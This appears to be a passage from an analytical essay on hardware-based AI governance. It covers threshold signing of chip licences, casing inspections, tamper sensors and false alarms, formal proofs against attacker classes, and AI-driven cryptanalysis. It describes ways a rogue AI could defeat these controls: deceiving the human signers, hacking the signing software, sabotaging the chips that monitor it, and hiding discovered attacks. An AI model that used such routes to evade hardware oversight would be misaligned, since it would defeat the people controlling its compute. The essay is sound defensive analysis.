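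A rule might accept a new licence policy only when at least five of seven governments sign it. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of corrupting or deceiving each signer independently, the chance of getting at least five signatures is about 0.5 percent. With one signer, it would be 20 percent.

However, the signers may not be independent. An AI could show all seven the same forged evidence of an emergency, or they might all consult the same AI model. If there were a 10 percent chance that one deception would fool all seven, the seven-signer rule would fail at least 10 percent of the time. Signers could reduce this risk by gathering their own evidence, using different advisers and confirming requests in person.

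Fast rule updates would make these precautions harder to follow. Davidad would like authorities to be able to update the rules on every chip perhaps every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI catastrophe. Officials in seven capitals couldn't examine evidence and meet in that time, so software would probably sign for them. An AI attacker might deceive or break into that software.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures. A sensible version would let two or three signers pause computation quickly but require five to relax a rule. An attacker who wanted to remove the chips' restrictions would still have to go through the slower process of getting five signatures.

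That arrangement makes it easier to stop chips that are doing legitimate work. Even under the ordinary rule, which requires five of the seven signers, an attacker who controlled three could block approval. With the same 20 percent chance of controlling each signer, the probability of controlling at least three is about 15 percent, roughly thirty times the probability of controlling at least five. If licences expired while approval was blocked, every chip would stop.

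### Inspecting casings and testing designs

Inspectors can check the casings of chips in service regularly because, unlike examining samples under a microscope, this doesn't destroy the chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each in its own casing, and inspectors examine 20 casings at random each week. If the owner has opened 30,000, the chance of missing them all on one visit is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1 percent. If the owner has opened 1,000, the chance is 82 percent on one visit but falls to 6 percent after 14 weeks, about the length of the training run on 30,000 H100s considered earlier. If the owner has opened only ten, the chance over the same period is 97 percent. Like sampling chips for trojans, these inspections work against illegal training but not against the theft of a single secret.

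These figures depend on inspectors recognising a casing that someone has opened and closed again, but researchers have defeated most ordinary seals. Petrie and Aarne describe a better method, in which the device calculates a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls. Damaging the mesh changes the key, so an inspector could check for tampering by asking the device to sign a fresh message, instead of judging whether a scratch looks suspicious. However, the calculation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and an attacker might read the key from the circuits while the device is using it.

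Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that imperfect inspections can still deter, because impromptu visits made secret violations harder. It's an awkward precedent because the convention has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Inspectors of AI chips would need guaranteed access.

Defenders can also use AI before the chips leave the factory. A manufacturer could run fault-searching software such as GlitchLab on prototypes for months. The robot that tested the radio sensor could map a casing's weak spots in the same way. Defenders have the full design files, as many samples as they can afford and no need to hide. O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers haven't yet tested existing tamper protections extensively on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Where chipmakers won't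 cooperate, they suggest starting with programmable chips as substitutes.

Timing favours attackers because an owner can attack a chip years after its release with much better AI than the manufacturer had when testing it before release. Testing after release helps with software flaws, which authorities can fix through updates, but they can't repair a weak mesh or a badly placed security block in a chip already in use. Designers should therefore leave a wide margin in the physical parts and make as much of the rest as possible updatable.

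### False alarms and deliberate self-destruction

A sensor sensitive enough to catch a skilled attacker will sometimes react to vibration or a failing fan. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt training on thousands of chips. If each chip in a cluster of 16,000 had a 1 percent chance per year of a false alarm, the cluster would have 160 alarms a year, or roughly one every two days. The interruptions alone would be tolerable. Petrie and Aarne note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day.

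A response that destroys the chip costs more. Losing 160 chips a year at $30,000 each would cost $4.8 million, or 1 percent of the cluster's price. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would normally consider added costs above 1 to 2 percent significant. Sealing a rack of 72 chips in one casing would make installation easier, but a single false alarm could then destroy more than $2 million of hardware.

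Using more sensors reduces the chance of missing an attack but increases the number of false alarms. If any one of ten sensors can trigger the response, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of a false response is about 1 percent per year. Requiring two sensors to agree would almost eliminate false responses caused by independent errors, but it would also let an attacker proceed after setting off only one. Errors are also not always independent, since a cooling failure could heat every casing in a hall at once.

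An attacker could cause such a failure on purpose. Someone who broke into the building's control system might switch off the cooling, and a saboteur might cut the power and wait for the sensors' batteries to run down. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues list the need for battery-backed monitoring as one obstacle to using secure enclosures. If the casing treats a low battery as an attack, a long power cut could destroy the chips, but if it doesn't, the attacker can open the casing once the battery is flat.

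This sabotage is much easier than escaping the rules, because an attacker has to get past every sensor to free a chip but only has to set off one to ruin it. A state might use it against a rival's data centres, a criminal could demand money not to use it, and a rogue AI could ruin the chips used to monitor it. A successful attack on 100,000 chips worth $30,000 each could cause $3 billion in damage, not counting the lost computing work.

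An attacker could also target the licensing system without going near a casing. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the authorisation keys would permanently disable the chips. Cutting the connection to the authoriser would stop them when their licences ran out. He recommends backups in several places, licences that last at least a few days, and a way to deliver new licences by satellite or by hand. Longer licences give operators more time to recover, but they also give an owner or a rogue AI more time to compute after the authorities withdraw permission.

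Designers can limit the damage by matching the casing's response to the threat. If it only erases keys, the manufacturer could load new ones after checking the device. An unusual temperature might only pause the chip until an inspector arrives, while a broken mesh would disable it permanently. Software should have no way to trigger permanent destruction, since one flaw could then destroy the whole fleet. Monitoring software could run on separate machines whose casings erase keys but leave the hardware intact.

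A skilled attacker would try to keep every reading in the range that causes only a pause. A pause may be enough if the chips' owner is in a treaty that allows inspections, because inspectors will come to look. A state that has expelled the inspectors can keep experimenting on paused chips indefinitely, so only permanent destruction stops it. The same chips may end up in either situation, and their designers have to choose the response in advance.

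Countries may refuse to buy chips that a foreign coalition could switch off. Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing a minimum level of performance that no later update could take away. Hospitals and businesses could then keep running modest AI systems during a dispute or an attack on the licensing system. But if the guaranteed mode had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

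## Can a proof cover an attacker whose abilities are unknown?

Tegmark and Omohundro prefer proofs to tests partly because designers can't test a chip against an attack that nobody has invented yet. A single proof can cover a whole class of attackers, including those that use methods no human would think of. But somebody has to define the class, and an AI may gain abilities that the definition leaves out.

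### What the guarantee has to state

A proof about a secured chip needs a mathematical model of the device, a definition of a violation and a class of attackers. Designers define the class by setting limits on the attackers' tools, time, access and knowledge.

| Limit on | Example | An attacker outside the class |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mechanical drills only | Someone with a laser |
| Time | 90 days alone with the device | An owner who keeps inspectors out for years |
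| Access | One device | An owner with thousands of devices to practise on |
| Knowledge | The published design, but no keys | A thief who bribed someone at the factory for the keys |

If C is the class and ε is the highest chance of a violation that the designers will accept, the guarantee has this form:

For every attacker A in C, P(A causes a violation) ≤ ε.

Suppose a device opens only for a secret, random 128-bit key, and an attacker can only submit guesses, up to 2^60 of them. Each guess rules out one key, so the chance of success is at most 2^60/2^128, or about one in 3 × 10^20. This bound holds however intelligent the attacker is, because reasoning doesn't help anyone guess a random number. But it doesn't apply to an attacker who reads the key out of the chip with an ion beam. A proof can therefore cover an attacker of unknown intelligence if it assumes limits on what the attacker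 can physically do. An attack-potential score gives less assurance, since it reflects only the best attack that evaluators know about.

A bound for one device also gives a bound for a fleet. If each of 100,000 devices has at most a one in a million chance of failing, the expected number of failures is at most 0.1, so the chance of even one failure is at most 10 percent. The chance that 10,000 or more fail is at most 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000, even if a shared flaw makes them all fail together. These bounds hold only if the class of attackers covered by the proof includes those who can practise on the rest of the fleet.

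### A theorem about a drill

Suppose the walls of a device's casing contain parallel wires 0.1 millimetres wide, with gaps of 0.2 millimetres between them, and the device raises an alarm when a wire breaks. One gap and the two wires beside it span 0.4 millimetres, so any wider drill must cut right through at least one wire, wherever it enters. A narrower drill could leave every wire at least partly intact.

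A drill wider than the gaps between the wires will break a wire, however carefully the attacker plans, but a drill 0.15 millimetres wide fits through. An attacker might also dissolve the wall with a solvent that leaves the metal intact, and then push the wires apart. The designers also assumed, without proving it, that the device would detect a broken wire. An attacker could get around this by attaching a bypass to the wire on either side of the intended hole, so that current keeps flowing after the drill cuts it. The theorem would still be true, because the drill does break a wire, but the alarm would stay silent.

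Designers could extend the proof to cover thinner drills, solvents and bypasses. They would have to model what each new method does to the casing wall, and the proof would still cover only the methods they had modelled. Davidad's argument that every attack has to cross the casing's surface helps designers organise the list of methods, but doesn't show that the list is complete.

Let δ be the chance that an attacker uses a method outside the class at some point in the chip's life. The total chance of a violation is then at most ε + δ. If δ is 5 percent, reducing ε from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the bound only from 5.1 to about 5 percent. More mathematics can reduce ε, but estimating δ means forecasting what attackers will be able to do.

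### Does a missing proof mean that an attack exists?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that designers have no safe alternative to proof. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement true in all models has a proof. Since even the largest computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might well find.

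In Gödel's theorem, a model is any mathematical structure that satisfies a given set of axioms. Suppose the axioms describe a casing's wires and alarm but not the thickness of its wall. Even if the real wall is ten centimetres of steel, nobody can prove from these axioms that drilling through it takes at least an hour, because a casing with a paper-thin wall also satisfies them. The proof is missing because the description is incomplete, so its absence doesn't show whether anyone can get into the device.

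The argument does work for a finite system that the designers have described completely, and there it doesn't need Gödel's theorem. A program could start from the system's initial state and follow every possible step until it either reached a forbidden state, in which case the route would be an attack, or ran out of new states, in which case the record of the search would be a proof. But each bit of memory doubles the number of states. A system with 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers can often find a much shorter proof, but if they fail to find one, they still don't know whether an attack exists.

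Some violations are also possible but too unlikely to matter. A lucky guess can open any lock that has a finite number of keys, so nobody can prove that a person without the key will never open it, and the useful thing to prove is that the chance is tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this elsewhere in the paper, where they list proving that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits as an open challenge.

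A larger difficulty is that a device has physical properties, such as voltages, temperatures and a casing, that are missing from a description of it as a computer with a finite number of states. In a purely digital description of memory, reading one row never changes another, yet Rowhammer attackers flip bits in one row by reading another. A proof based on that description would be logically correct, but the attack would still succeed. Tegmark and Omohundro mention the A2 trojan, which hides its trigger in the charge on a capacitor, and they say a key challenge is to limit the errors that arise when engineers treat a physical object as a computation.

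The challenge on tamper detection has two goals. The first is hardware that is "provably safe against specified levels of attack", which is a guarantee for a stated class of attackers. The second is proof that a device can detect every physically possible attack. This is much harder because it would require a complete list of what physics allows someone to do to a casing.

The more modest goal of safety up to a specified level of attack is a reasonable engineering target, but it weakens their argument that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They reject unproved designs because a powerful AI may find the remaining flaw, and the same AI could look for an attack above the specified level.

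### The dispute over models

A related family of proposals, called Guaranteed Safe AI, would check an AI's outputs against a formal model of the world and a statement of what counts as safe. Omohundro and Davidad helped develop it. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that any guarantees "will not be guarantees about the world itself". Nora Ammann quotes him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, along with his example of NASA's Perseverance mission. Engineers proved that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

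Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. If a proof depends on a model of the world, its supporters have to convince everyone that the model is accurate enough. He thinks the difficulty remains and they have "just moved it around a bit". He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

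Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is sound, meaning that it contains no false claims. For example, it might contain only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Similarly, designers don't have to predict which drill an attacker will choose if they can prove that the casing detects every drill down to 0.05 millimetres, at any angle and speed. This is a good answer to Dickson when designers know the range of actions an attacker could take.

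No useful guarantee would survive an attacker who can set any voltage anywhere inside the casing, because that attacker could switch the proof checker's output from "refuse" to "approve". Designers could still be drawn to this assumption for safety, since it would cover lasers, electromagnetic pulses and many future tools. The drill theorem is a small example of a model that is both sound and informative, so a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ammann's essay was too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that anyone could build such models. For a whole chip, though, designers would need to assume limits on the attacker that are loose enough to be true and strict enough to prove something. Choosing those limits is the threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

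He is therefore right that the difficulty moves into the model, but moving it has some benefit. Ammann points out that the approach makes its assumptions explicit, so different people can check them. If a treaty covered a chip, a rival state's engineers could read the list of attacks the model allows and name a missing one, which is easier than judging a general assurance that the casing is strong.

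Omohundro replies to Dickson that existing physical theories predict everything that happens at ordinary energies, and that an attacker would need enormous amounts of energy to leave this range. Designers could therefore calculate what an adversary of a specified class can do. But the attacks on the RP2350 chip needed no new physics. Its makers knew about lasers and electromagnetic pulses, and still overestimated their detectors. Engineers can use physics to calculate what a laser pulse does to a particular circuit, but only if they first think of that attack.

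Ammann also says that Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles. For chips, the guarantee could fail well before an AI reached that point, because a finer drill or a cheaper ion-beam machine would be enough to defeat it.

The two sides also disagree about how much certainty the proposals promise. Dickson understood them to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach aims for a quantifiable bound on the risk. The formula above gives such a bound, but it holds only while the attacker stays within the class.

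To catch errors in the model, Ammann would add monitors that compare a system's behaviour with the model's predictions and switch the system to a more cautious mode when they differ. The same LessWrong commenter supports monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if anyone had a real guarantee. But a conditional guarantee gives designers a good reason to monitor its conditions. If a proof assumes that the casing stays below 60 degrees, the chip should pause at 61. An attacker with an unforeseen method might still keep every measured quantity within its normal range.

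Dickson also asked how anyone can know that a real machine matches the one in the proof. Ammann suggests binding the proof to the machine cryptographically, perhaps with flexHEG, and accepts that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. This may work for a power station's control system that has a flexHEG device attached, but it is circular when the proof is about the flexHEG device itself. Inspectors would still have to use a microscope to compare sample chips with the design.

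### Why the class goes out of date

Designers have to choose the class of attackers a proof covers before the chips are manufactured, but attackers can keep improving until the last chip leaves service. If guarded chips took almost eight years to become standard, as Petrie and Aarne think possible, that choice would be almost eight years old by then.

AI can also improve abruptly. The slides for the talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) describe a sudden leap in leading models' ability to attack ciphers. Around mid-2025, the speaker was struck to hear respected security professionals admit that the models were better than they were at finding vulnerabilities. A designer who had defined the attacker class in 2024 based on that year's AI models would have been badly wrong a year or two later.

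Suppose the chance that someone gains an ability outside the class is 1 percent a year at first and doubles every two years. The total chance is about 6 percent over four years but 48 percent over ten, so most of the risk comes late in the chip's life. If three years pass between fixing the design and delivering the chip, four years of service will end in the seventh year, when the total has reached about 20 percent.

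### When a trusted assumption turns out to be false

Many proofs in cryptography have the form "if this mathematical problem is hard, no attacker in the class can break the cipher". The condition is effectively another limit on the attacker, because it assumes that nobody can solve the problem quickly. In October 2026, AI disproved one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to n.

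OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than that. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, the exponent is roughly n log log n/√(log n), and a computer-checked proof confirms a slightly weaker version. Anthropic published its own refutation in the same week. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one a month later.

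The refutation doesn't break any deployed cipher. An attacker can write the search for a cipher's key as a satisfiability puzzle, but the new method offers no advantage on a puzzle of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Mathematicians have known faster-than-exponential factoring methods for decades, so RSA's security never depended on the hypothesis.

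The refutation removes the support for results that assumed the hypothesis. Fortnow's example is finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network, which researchers believed to be slow because the hypothesis implied it. Such problems may still be hard, but the old argument no longer shows that they are. The method gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

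If a chip's guarantee had assumed the hypothesis, its proof would still be valid but worthless, because the hypothesis is false. It was already false in 1999, so for 27 years the guarantee would have depended on nobody knowing an existing method. OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found, but a state or a rogue AI that discovered a practical attack would have good reason to keep it secret, and the chip's designers might not learn that their guarantee had failed.

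Two other results from 2026 are closer to practical cryptography. In July, an AI found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The attack roughly halves HAWK's security, measured in bits. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but it was far along in the evaluation for a future standard, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several ciphers designed to resist quantum computers rely on lattice problems. Brumfiel (2026), in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, reports that experts see no immediate risk and that the attack may never be usable. Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'*, reports that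 Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT also says it won't threaten today's encryption.

These results matter for a chip that has a cipher built permanently into its wiring, because its designers have to choose a cipher that will stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. They are no reason to stop trusting online banking, since a bank can replace its software when an attack becomes practical.

### Keeping the guarantee valid

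Extra security margin is the simplest remedy, and it works well against attacks like the one on HAWK. Suppose an attacker can try 10^18 possibilities a second. If a discovery cut a cipher from 128 bits of security to 64, that attacker could break it in about 18 seconds. If the designers had started with 256 bits, the same discovery would leave 128, still far beyond the attacker's reach. Green notes that doubling HAWK's key sizes could in theory restore its security, but would make it less efficient.

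Margin helps much less when the attacker's work grows slowly with key length, as it would for a large quantum computer that could break RSA. If the work grew with the cube of the key length, doubling the length would make the attack take only eight times as long. Physical margins have a similar weakness, since a finer mesh stops smaller drills but may do nothing against a laser.

Mixing designs helps against a discovery that affects only one of them. A chip could require every licence to carry two signatures based on different mathematical problems. If each method had a 10 percent chance of failing during the chip's life, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, would be a poor pair because one quantum computer could break both. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically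 relevant quantum computers* reports that this threat may arrive sooner than many scientists predicted. Pairing an elliptic-curve signature with a lattice-based one would be safer, although both might still be broken if AI found an attack on lattices and engineers built a powerful enough quantum computer.

Another remedy is to give the guarantee an expiry date. Ammann proposes approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. Usage licences could do this for chips. Each year, a testing team could attack sample devices with the newest AI models and tools, and the authorities would renew the licences only if the devices withstood the attacks. The expiry date has to come from a forecast, and licences have to lapse by default, because waiting for evidence of a successful attack would give a secret attacker unlimited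 time.

Expiry limits chips that still obey their licences, but an owner who has bypassed the licensing circuit can ignore the date. An owner could also store expired chips until better tools became available. The authorities would therefore have to collect or destroy old chips, and count them as carefully as new ones. A state that had left the treaty would keep its stock, so expiry offers little protection against an overt attacker.

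A replacement schedule also lets designers update the parts that software can't change. If they replaced a chip after four years, the next generation could have a finer mesh, new sensors and different ciphers, based on a more recent attacker class. Under the illustrative risks above, retiring a chip at the end of the seventh year instead of the tenth would reduce the total chance of an outdated attacker class from 48 to 20 percent. This reduction depends on removing the old chips from use. Leading developers already replace their hardware often, but smaller companies keep older chips running and would have to pay to retire them early.

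Designers can also use AI to attack a design before they commit to it. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking ciphers at an ideal time, because the world is already moving to new ones that resist quantum computers. Problems that survive the AI's attacks would deserve more confidence. A chipmaker could wait to see which candidates survive before building one into its wiring. Such testing gives less assurance about the casing, because an AI can test a cipher with computing power alone, while a test of the mesh is limited to the tools that exist at the time.
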